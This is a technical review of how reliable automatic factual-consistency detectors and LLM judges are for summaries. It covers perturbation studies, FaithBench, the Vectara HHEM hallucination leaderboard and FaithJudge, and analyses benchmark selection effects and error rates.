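Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *ThinknCheck* that a model with only 1 billion parameters scores 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above MiniCheck-7B. But it trained on 24,100 examples from the benchmark's own development set, which contains the same kinds of text as the test set, so the comparison with MiniCheck is not like-for-like. The claims and labels came from the original datasets, and GPT-4o-mini supplied only the written reasoning. The result shows that a very small model can do well with suitable human-labelled data.

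Rao and colleagues also report that MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than chance, on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. But Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8% for the same model on 89 cleaned examples from SciFact. Cleaning the labels is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so one of the two studies may have run or scored the model incorrectly. The 50.0% is more suspect, because a version of ThinknCheck without written reasoning scored 21.7% in the same test, far below chance.

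### Does the improvement carry over?

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) returned to injecting errors, using language models to add them to correct texts in nine different ways. Some of these cover mistakes that FactCC's rules left out, such as presenting a forecast as a fact or shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Annotators who checked 100 of the training examples agreed with 95% of the intended errors.

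On a test set with errors of the same kinds, their best classifier averaged 92.3% across the error types and correct texts, and GPT-5 averaged 49.1%. On FRANK, which contains human-labelled errors from real summarizers, the same classifier had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% and GPT-5 76.5%. The scores are not directly comparable, because the first test required naming the type of error and the second only detecting one. Still, the classifier's 43-point lead on its makers' error categories shrank to less than one point on natural errors.

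The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests also appears in finance. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic financial claims raised MiniCheck-7B's F1 from 67% to 86% on held-out claims generated the same way. On Fin-Fact, a separate set of financial claims, F1 rose from 53% to 61%.

MiniCheck's synthetic examples improved detection of natural errors even though about a fifth of their labels were wrong, so the use of synthetic data does not in itself explain why FactCC failed on new kinds of summaries. The important difference is what a classifier must do to predict the labels. It could get most of FactCC's labels right from the wording of the sentence alone. To predict MiniCheck's labels, it usually has to find evidence in the document, and for ClearCheck's it has to follow a chain of evidence across several documents. Synthetic examples can teach these skills, but measuring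 how well a classifier has learned them requires a test on natural errors.

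## Ramprasad and Wallace's tests of what the scores respond to

A detector can agree with human labels without checking consistency. Consistent summaries tend to reuse more of the source's words and names, so a detector that only measured this overlap would often be right. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether the scores of six detectors depend on consistency or on such surface features. Several of the scores changed at least as much after harmless edits as after real errors were corrected, and adding text with no content raised most of the six scores.

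The six detectors cover all four families. QuestEval uses question answering, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are specially trained classifiers. UniEval prompts a T5 model with a yes-or-no question about the text. The sixth detector is an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a consistency score.

### What surface features can predict

Ramprasad and Wallace reduced each summary to six simple measurements: its overlap in word pairs with the source, the share of its names that occur in the source, how closely its sentences resemble their nearest source sentences, the share of its words that are new, the share of its sentences that are new, and how much shorter it is than the source. They then trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from these numbers alone. The training data were mostly older news summaries. The test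 data came from other datasets, mostly with output from large language models.

The network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on summaries of documents, and better than those three on summaries of dialogues. AlignScore, MiniCheck and the LLM judge beat it. The six measurements barely capture who did what to whom. For instance, swapping the buyer and the seller in one sentence of a long summary would hardly change their values. The benchmarks must therefore contain many errors that can be detected from surface features.

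Ramprasad and Wallace trained a second set of networks to predict each detector's scores from the same measurements. The predictions had moderate to strong rank correlations with the real scores, weakest for UniEval and the LLM judge. These correlations don't prove that the detectors use surface features, because even a perfect detector's scores would correlate with overlap if consistent summaries overlap more with their sources.

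In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five detectors on 11 datasets and found a more specific bias against texts that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant parts of the source. FactCC's makers had noticed in 2020 that it wrongly rejected the same kinds of sentence. The five detectors were also inconsistent with each other.

In the version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace also used the small network to sort the test summaries into easy, medium and hard groups. All six detectors did worst on the hard group.

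The hard group consists of the network's mistakes, which makes the drop difficult to interpret. Wrong human labels are overrepresented in this group, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the network classifies 70% of the summaries correctly, whether or not the label is right. Its predictions would differ from 270 of the 900 right labels and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. About 21% of the labels in the hard group would then be wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. A perfect detector that used no surface features would therefore appear to score 79% on the hard group and 95% on the others. Heavily reworded summaries may also be harder for even a careful reader to judge.

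So the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a detector relies on surface features. The hard group is still useful for comparing detectors, since one that does well only on the easy summaries adds little beyond what counting words would show. But finding out what causes a score to change requires editing the summary and scoring it again.

### Corrections and harmless edits

For the second experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace used pairs of summaries from an existing dataset, GenAudit. Each pair contained a summary that human annotators had found inconsistent and a version in which people had corrected the errors with minimal edits. A good detector should give the corrected version a higher score.

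They also had a GPT-4 model edit the inconsistent summaries in ways that shouldn't change their facts. It paraphrased them, simplified them, replaced words with synonyms, reduced their vocabulary, reordered their sentences, or reworded them with negations that kept the meaning. Another edit added a sentence from the source that had little to do with the summary. The original errors remained, so the scores should have stayed about the same. The table compares the effect of correcting the errors with the effect of adding a source sentence without correcting them.

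| Detector | Errors corrected | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change on average | Large rise |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | Large rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | About the same rise as for correction |
| AlignScore | Large rise | About the same rise as for correction |
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Smaller rise than for correction |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Large rise | Smaller rise than for correction |

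Adding a true sentence to an incorrect summary raised its QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores more than correcting the summary did. Averaging explains at least part of this. In Laban and colleagues' example, where one of three summary sentences had no support, adding a sentence copied from the source would raise the average from 0.67 to about 0.75.

The change is correct if the score is meant to measure how much of a text is supported, because the share of supported sentences has risen from two in three to three in four. But most of the human labels are defined by whether the text contains an error, and the change is wrong by that standard, which is the one Ramprasad and Wallace use.

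Averaging can't explain the effect of negation. Scores fell when the editing model introduced negations that preserved the meaning, most clearly for MiniCheck, UniEval and the LLM judge. For example, one summary said a writer "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. The edited version, which is clumsy but means much the same, said the writer did not realise the test was not on the day they thought.

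UniEval and SummaC-Conv responded more to harmless edits than to corrections. AlignScore and MiniCheck responded well to corrections, but also to several kinds of harmless edit. The LLM judge was the steadiest, though it handled negation poorly.

Mujahid and colleagues later applied similar edits to summaries of long documents. They used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, whose scores hardly changed except after negation, especially for court judgments. UniEval's scores fell after negation on all three types of document. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS were the least reliable overall, and AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when court summaries were paraphrased or condensed. The trouble with negation therefore extends to long documents and to more than one version of MiniCheck.

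Both studies used language models to make the edits. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the edits, and Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an entailment model, which may have the same weaknesses as the detectors under test. Some of the "harmless" edits probably did change a fact, and negation edits seem the most likely to have done so. On the other hand, average changes can make a detector look steadier than it is. If paraphrasing raised half the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the average change would be zero, but many verdicts near the threshold would flip.

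### Scores for text without content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores using short pieces of text that contain no facts about the subject of the source. When this text replaced the summary, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. The LLM judge was less affected.

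They compared these artificial gains with the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by small ones such as Llama-7B. The gains were often bigger, even though the large models' summaries are presumably more consistent. On a leaderboard that used one of these four detectors, a weak model could outrank a strong one by adding the same empty text to every summary.

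The published examples help explain how this works, but Ramprasad and Wallace selected them for their large effects, so the effects are larger than is typical. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average of the first two scores.

| Detector | Unsupported claim | Empty text | Both together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
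| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is the average of the two parts' scores. The empty text apparently diluted the unsupported claim rather than making MiniCheck more confident in it. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would have kept the result at 0.005, but a long summary would then fail whenever the classifier underrated a single sentence. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is well above the average, so dilution doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

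The high scores for empty text on its own are harder to fault. Text that makes no claims contains nothing unsupported, so it is consistent by a strict definition, though useless as a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that detectors also measure whether a text covers the important content of its source. This would lower these scores, but it would mix consistency with coverage, which is a different quality.

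Ramprasad and Wallace raise the objection that no summarizer writes like this, so the inputs are outside the classifiers' training distribution and odd behaviour on them is weak evidence of how the classifiers score ordinary summaries. They reply that developers offer these detectors as tools for any pair of source and summary, so it is unclear what would count as outside the distribution.

The reply is convincing for leaderboards and for training, where a developer or the training process may be optimizing for the score. It is weaker for a company that checks summaries from a model developed without the detector. For that company, the artificial gains matter little, but the results for corrections and paraphrases still apply because summarizers paraphrase all the time.

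### Earlier tests with controlled edits

Researchers had been testing detectors with deliberate edits for several years. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) sorted 140 of FactCC's mistakes by cause. The largest group, 31%, were correct sentences that FactCC had rejected because they left out a detail. Different ways of referring to the same person accounted for 17%, and wrong verbs, adjectives or nouns for 12%. Chen, Liu and Qiu then wrote rules for four kinds of edit and applied them to six sets of sentences, which gave 24 tests for six detectors.

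The hardest edit replaced a verb or adjective with its opposite, such as "white" with "black". FactCC classified only 13% of these edited sentences correctly, compared with 86% of its usual test sentences. That comparison exaggerates the drop, because most of the usual sentences are consistent and all the edited ones are inconsistent. It is fairer to compare the 13% with FactCC's performance on natural errors, of which it detected about 55%. FactCC did much better when the edit changed names, as the rules used to create its training data did.

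Chen and colleagues also retrained FactCC on a subset of its data, with and without 34,912 examples of their edits. The table shows raw accuracy in per cent on FactCC's test sentences.

| Edit to the test sentences | Without the added examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 9.0 | 80.5 |
| Number or date changed | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Name changed | 82.1 | 87.3 |
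| Phrase or clause removed | 86.1 | 96.7 |

The extra training nearly eliminated the weakness to opposites but did not change accuracy on the unedited sentences, which was still about what a classifier would get by passing every sentence. On two other sets of unedited CNN/DailyMail sentences, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports similar problems with AlignScore. The metric gave 0.99 to a correct sentence about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, and 0.97 when the name was changed to "Mari Louze". Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" in another correct sentence cut its score from 0.98 to 0.02. The comma example is the clearer failure because the change doesn't affect the meaning, whereas "Mari Louze" could be considered a spelling mistake rather than a factual error.

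On a larger test with slightly altered names, AlignScore had a ROC-AUC of 64.3%. Wang and colleagues trained a new classifier on a cleaned tenth of AlignScore's data, and it scored 64.0%. Adding training examples with altered names and numbers raised this to 84.8%, but the average over four general benchmarks rose only from 82.3% to 83.1%. As with FactCC, training on a particular kind of edit mostly improved the classifier's performance on that kind of edit.

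Another early test found, like Goyal and Durrett's study, that good results on artificial errors did not carry over to real ones. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries and checked whether ten automatic scores fell as the errors increased. Two versions of ROUGE sometimes rose instead. FEQA, a question-answering metric, had a perfect correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors in XSum summaries, but Gabriel and colleagues calculated it from only three averages, one for each number of errors. On 250 real XSum summaries with human labels, FEQA's correlation with the level of error was 0.04, and the best of the ten metrics reached only −0.17.

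The most recent of these tests varies the degree of error. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 answers to questions from Google searches and had a language model make each one worse in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step changed the date of the Declaration from July to August, and the last changed the text to say that the colonies escaped from Spanish rule. The evaluators compared each version with the original answer, which served as the source.

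The study's 2025 experiments compared LLM judges with pipelines that split an answer into claims and check each one. Scores from a pipeline based on GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of −0.87 with the number of steps. For six judges, all open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. Some of this difference could come from the use of different models. Llama 3.3 70B allows a closer comparison because it was used in both roles. The correlation was −0.74 when it was the judge and −0.83 when it split the answers into claims for an entailment model to check.

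The test somewhat favours pipelines, because each step makes more of the claims false and a pipeline's score depends on how many are false. A judge may reasonably give a very low score after the first serious error, which leaves little room to go lower. The ranking of the five versions is a better test for judges. Llama's rank correlation was −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 in the pipeline, so claim-wise scoring still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

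These findings don't contradict those of Ramprasad and Wallace. Gharsallah and colleagues point out that their own tests checked only whether scores fall when facts become wrong, not whether they stay the same when the facts are unchanged. A detector can pass the first test and still fail the second. AlignScore, for example, responds to both corrections and padding.

### LLM judges and prior knowledge

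The LLM judge did best in Ramprasad and Wallace's edit experiments, but its world knowledge can interfere with its scores when the source contradicts that knowledge. Smaller classifiers may have less of this problem. Similar interference occurred when Peisakhovsky and colleagues' judges accepted true but unsupported statements.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on counterfactual sources, which had been altered to state something false. The judge scored one summary that agreed with the altered source and another that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was not counterfactual. This increase shows that prior knowledge affects the scores, but a rate of 3.1% hardly fits the abstract's suggestion that the judge relies more on its own knowledge than on the source.

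The effects are much larger when judges grade short answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. The judges still only had to compare the two answers. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. The judges often rejected candidates that agreed with the new reference.

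Lee and colleagues tested whether the replacement alone lowered the judges' accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference matched the judge's own answer. More believable wrong references also lowered accuracy less, by 22 points for GPT-4o on the science questions.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Stricter instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66 points, although this helped when the wrong reference was believable. Newer models did far better. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on each of the four datasets. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the version that doesn't.

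The difference between 3% and 49 points probably has several causes. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only which of two summaries scored higher, while Lee and colleagues required a correct verdict on each answer. A source document also gives a judge more information than a reference of a few words, and some of the random references were absurd. The results for short answers are therefore a reason to suspect that judges may misjudge summaries too, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

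*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading answers. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa 0.79) was lower than their agreement with each other (0.90). The paper suggests that the problem may be worse with GPT-5.2, but it infers this from the model's knowledge and performance on other tasks, not from its verdicts as a judge. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Users of older or smaller judges have more reason to worry, particularly if their sources are fiction, contain mistakes, or report events after the judge's training.

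## FaithBench and the Vectara leaderboard: summaries that pass despite errors

The Vectara hallucination leaderboard ranks language models by how often a consistency classifier called HHEM finds errors in their summaries. HHEM's open version passed about 92% of the wrong summaries in FaithBench, a test set deliberately filled with hard cases. On a more ordinary set of summaries, it still passed more than 60% of the wrong ones. A newer commercial version misses far fewer, according to Vectara's own tests. The evidence is mixed on whether HHEM ranks models in the right order despite these misses.

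### How the leaderboard works

Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, launched its leaderboard in 2023 together with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) asked each language model to summarize each of 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail, concisely and using only the passage. A model's "hallucination rate" was the share of its summaries that HHEM labelled inconsistent. Some models refused some of the documents, so Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 that every model had summarized.

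By April 2025, these rates ran from 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29.9% for Falcon-7B, a small, old open model. A dozen models fell between 0.7% and 1.5%. On 831 documents, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about one summary, and a rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.35 points. Much of the order among those dozen models could therefore be due to chance, even if every verdict was right.

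Vectara gave this crowding as one reason for replacing the documents in late 2025. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult texts, such as a reference manual for a processor. The prompt now also forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. If a model declines to summarize an article, that doesn't count as an error, but it lowers the model's answer rate, which Vectara reports separately.

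The leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version of the detector, and counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. DEV.co's directory entry for the project, *hallucination-leaderboard*, lists its last update as May 11, 2026.

The new rates are much higher. At launch, the lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. In a May 2026 snapshot reproduced by CodingFleet (2026), rates were still above 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (12.0%).

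Surprisingly, some of the strongest models of their time did worse than a small one. They may add more inferences of their own, which the prompt forbids. They may also reword more freely, and several earlier studies found that consistency classifiers tend to reject correct paraphrases. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because Vectara keeps the articles private to prevent developers from tuning their models to them.

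Vectara has a commercial interest in these evaluations. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and one of its language models ranked fourth on the April 2025 leaderboard. Its staff also co-wrote the two studies that provide most of the evidence on how well HHEM works. Both studies report poor results for HHEM, which makes those results easier to believe, but the favourable figures for Vectara's newer methods deserve more caution.

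### How the FaithBench summaries were chosen

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from the original leaderboard's documents and summaries. The summaries came from ten models in eight families, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Most of these models were the smallest current ones in their families, because cheap models are the most widely used.

People can carefully label only a few hundred summaries, so Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid obvious cases. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, an entailment model called True-NLI, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and considered only passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. After they removed passages that contained stray captions or advertisements, or that required knowledge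 of European sports, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained. Half of the passages have between 106 and 380 words.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful parts of each summary. They called an addition "benign" if the passage didn't support it but common knowledge or logic did, and "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or had no basis at all. They used "questionable" for cases where reasonable readers might disagree. A summary with nothing marked counted as consistent. Two or three people labelled each summary independently, then discussed their differences, which were sometimes large.

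In the conference version of the paper, the detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 48.7% for the first version of HHEM to 62.3% for RAGAS, which had GPT-4o check each claim separately. Unwanted and questionable summaries counted as inconsistent. Most errors were of the more harmful kind, in which a detector passed an inconsistent summary. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of errors were unwanted hallucinations passed as consistent. False alarms made up a larger share of the MiniCheck classifiers' errors, at 24% to 30%.

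### Why the selection lowers the scores

Suppose two detectors each judge 90% of summaries correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18% of the summaries. One detector is right and the other wrong each time they disagree, so their average accuracy on a test made up only of these summaries is 50%. It would also be 50% if both were right 99% of the time. With five detectors, the average can differ from 50%, because the vote can split four to one in favour of the right answer, but selecting for disagreement still removes most of the summaries that all five judged correctly.

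FaithBench therefore can't show how often a detector misses errors in ordinary summaries. It is also a poor basis for ranking detectors, because it penalizes the five used to select its summaries more directly than the others. And it mostly leaves out errors that all five missed, which may be the ones a user has most reason to worry about.

The selection is probably not the only reason for the low scores. AlignScore and the MiniCheck models, which do well on average, played no part in it and still scored only 50% to 55% on these summaries. Their similarity to the detectors used in the selection may explain why they did poorly on the same passages.

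### How many wrong summaries passed

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, retested the detectors with cleaner labels. They gave each summary the worst label that a majority of its annotators supported, then dropped summaries labeled benign or questionable, leaving 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open's score rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%, which suggests that borderline cases don't explain its low score.

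The study gives balanced accuracy and macro F1 for each detector but not how many errors each one missed. The two measures together are enough to work this out. If a detector flags a of the 396 wrong summaries and b of the 203 consistent ones, then

balanced accuracy = ½ (a/396 + (203 − b)/203)

macro F1 = ½ (2a/(a + b + 396) + 2(203 − b)/(802 − a − b))

A detector that passed every summary would have a macro F1 of 25.3%, and one that flagged every summary would have 39.8%, though both would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. So when balanced accuracy is close to 50%, macro F1 shows whether the detector tends to pass or flag summaries.

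AlignScore-large, given whole summaries, had a balanced accuracy of 50.3% and a macro-F1 of 26.1%, almost the same as if it had passed every summary. Flagging 3 of the wrong summaries and none of the consistent ones would give 50.4% and 26.2%, so AlignScore must have passed about 99% of the wrong summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open had 52.6% and 32.9%, which means it flagged about 30 wrong summaries, passed about 366, and wrongly flagged about 5 consistent ones.

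The last two columns of the table are derived this way for every row except FaithJudge, for which Tamber and colleagues published the counts. FaithJudge is an LLM judge that is also given human annotations. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Wrong summaries passed | Consistent summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large, whole summary | 50.3 | 26.1 | 99 | 0 |
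| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6 | 32.9 | 92 | 2 |
| MiniCheck-7B, whole summary | 55.7 | 47.3 | 70 | 19 |
| AlignScore-large, by claim | 62.8 | 59.6 | 45 | 29 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 66.7 | 63.7 | 40 | 26 |
| o3-mini-high as judge, whole summary | 68.8 | 60.7 | 56 | 6 |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini-high | 84.0 | 82.1 | 19 | 13 |

HHEM-2.1-Open was used to help select the articles, so its 92% is worse than it would be on an unselected set. AlignScore was not used in the selection, so its 99% is inflated only to the extent that the passages are hard for detectors in general. Even o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from early 2025 and the best judge without annotations, passed more than half of the wrong summaries.

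### Misses on less selected summaries

RAGTruth gives a fairer estimate of what HHEM misses, because its human-labelled summaries were not selected for detector disagreement. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the open and commercial versions of HHEM on RAGTruth, with the texts grouped by length. In every group, HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 37.7% of the wrong summaries and passed the rest. Its median score for a wrong summary was at least 0.643, well above the threshold of 0.5. This is a weak result, particularly because Vectara had used RAGTruth's training examples to train the model.

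HHEM-2.3 is a much better detector, at least on this dataset. In every group, it caught at least 75.8% of the wrong summaries and gave them a median score of at most 0.063. On TofuEval's meeting summaries, it caught 58.6% of the errors when the transcripts were short and 73.2% when they were longer. Vectara describes TofuEval's errors as subtler than RAGTruth's, with shifts in meaning and opinions presented as facts. The current leaderboard's detector may therefore miss between a quarter and two-fifths of wrong summaries. The summaries in both datasets came from models from around 2023, and newer models' errors could be harder to detect.

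The FaithBench labels also allow a rough check on the old leaderboard's error rates. At least one annotator found an unwanted hallucination in 55 of the 75 summaries by Qwen2.5-7B. The leaderboard used at most 1,000 documents, so even if the model's other summaries were all correct, its error rate would be at least 5.5%. Its reported rate on the April 2025 leaderboard was 2.8%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's 30 flagged summaries imply a rate of at least 3.0%, but its reported rate was 1.5%. The leaderboard's figures can be right only if about half of these labels are wrong, or if Vectara had since collected new summaries from the models.

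It isn't entirely clear which version of HHEM produced those figures. Vectara names the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues write that the leaderboard relied on the open version. The difference may not matter much, since the commercial HHEM-2.1 scored only 3 points higher than the open one on FaithBench.

### Scoring each claim separately

On FaithBench, HHEM and AlignScore were more accurate when they scored a summary claim by claim. Tamber and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to split each summary sentence into single claims, and the detectors checked each claim against the article. HHEM's balanced accuracy rose by 14 points and AlignScore-large's by 12.5.

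The likely reason is that a single error has little effect on the score of a whole summary, as in Laban and colleagues' three-sentence example. But each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If a summary fails whenever one of its claims does, and the classifier wrongly rejects 4% of correct claims, a fully correct summary of eight claims has a 28% chance of failing (assuming independent mistakes). Splitting summaries into claims therefore makes a detector stricter. With splitting, HHEM flagged 26% of the consistent summaries, up from 2%. Raising the threshold also makes a detector stricter, and might have produced some of the same gain by itself.

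The advantage does not hold consistently on other datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The two GPT-4o rows use different prompts, so splitting is not the only difference between them.

| Detector | Scoring | AggreFact, newest | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | By claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
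| AlignScore-large | Whole | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| AlignScore-large | By claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Whole | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | By claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | Whole | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | By claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 |

On the first three datasets, MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o did worse when they checked each claim separately than when they checked the whole summary. They were already fairly good at finding an error in a whole summary, so splitting it into claims led to more false alarms than additional errors caught. Many AggreFact summaries also come from XSum and are only one sentence long, which leaves little to split.

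FaithBench favours claim-wise scoring because Bao and colleagues selected its passages using verdicts on whole summaries. The selection didn't use HHEM's verdicts on single claims, so it penalises them less. This can't explain AlignScore's similar gain, but it is a reason not to expect HHEM to gain 14 points elsewhere. On the other three datasets, splitting summaries into claims changed HHEM's score by +3, −3 and −8.5 points.

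### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge to improve on both classifiers and ordinary LLM judges. Before judging a summary, the LLM reads other summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their errors. Each annotation gives the faulty words, the related part of the article and the label. In the FaithBench test, the LLM judged each summary after reading the nine other annotated summaries of the same article.

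With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt without annotations. It passed 74 of the 396 wrong summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. When it was given more annotated summaries, it caught more errors with only slightly more false alarms. It was less dependable on borderline cases and passed 50 of the 84 summaries with benign additions.

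The annotations probably help because different models make the same mistakes about the same passage. Some FaithBench passages were written to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two people in the same profession. If several of the nine other summaries mix up the two people, the judge can see from their annotations what to look for in the tenth, so it is partly looking up known errors rather than finding new ones.

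FaithJudge can't check a summary of a new document until people have annotated other summaries of that document, which rules it out for most companies that want to check their own model's output. It suits a leaderboard, where the documents stay the same and each new model can be tested without new labels. But the annotated examples come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they may not cover the mistakes a newer model makes.

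The gain is also smaller on documents that weren't selected for difficulty. With the same judge, the annotations raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries and from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

Tamber and colleagues give an example of the errors FaithJudge can catch. A news article described an explosion at a Chinese factory that made paraxylene, "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical". Grok 3's summary dropped the word "reportedly". It also said that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, whereas the article said only that none had been reported. FaithJudge flagged both changes. It also flagged the statement that the factory "was relocated from Xiamen", because the article called Xiamen the planned site. This last flag is more debatable, since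 the article itself uses the word "relocate".

The judges in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would perform. LLM judges have since improved markedly on other consistency benchmarks, and the 68.8% for a judge without annotations is probably out of date. A current model might match FaithJudge's 84.0% without annotations.

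### Can the leaderboard still rank models?

A detector that misses most errors might still rank models correctly, and FaithBench contains evidence that the leaderboard did. Bao and colleagues list ten models' leaderboard positions next to their error rates according to the annotators. The rank correlation is 0.86 for unwanted hallucinations, and 0.90 when questionable and benign ones count as well. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo came first and second on the leaderboard and had the fewest unwanted hallucinations. Mistral-7B was last on the leaderboard and second to last according to the annotators.

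The two findings are compatible because a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. It multiplies each gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is about 0.05 for HHEM-2.1-Open on FaithBench. The annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's summaries and 40% of GPT-4o's. HHEM would shrink that 33-point gap to less than 2 points, or about one summary in 75, which is too small to rank the models reliably using these hard passages alone.

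But the leaderboard also included hundreds of easier documents. On RAGTruth's more ordinary summaries, the factor is about 0.29, which is enough to distinguish models with clearly different error rates when there are many documents. Models that make many obvious errors presumably also tend to make many subtle ones, so ranking models by their obvious errors can also rank them correctly by their subtle ones.

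Suppose model A makes 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors in 1,000 summaries, and model B makes 20 and 80. A detector that catches all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones would report rates of 1% and 2%. It would miss 80% of the errors and still rank the models correctly. The ranking would be wrong if a third model made 5 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. The detector would report a rate of 0.5% and put that model first, although it makes the most errors.

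Qwen2.5-7B may be a real example. Of the ten models, it had the most unwanted hallucinations according to the annotators but the third-lowest hallucination rate on the April 2025 leaderboard. The rates on that leaderboard have a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the annotators' ranking. Counting all types of hallucination, Tamber and colleagues also found 16 inversions, which are pairs of models that the leaderboard and the annotators put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a random order would have 22 or 23 inversions on average.

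Neither study explains why the leaderboard agreed with the annotators so much better in the first comparison than in the second. Vectara may have changed the version of HHEM or tested newer versions of the models in between. The samples are also small. With ten models, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance, and a measured 0.86 is compatible with a true value of around 0.5. Each model's human error rate is based on only 75 summaries, all from passages chosen for their difficulty. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the leaderboard is reliable, and the later results weaken it further.

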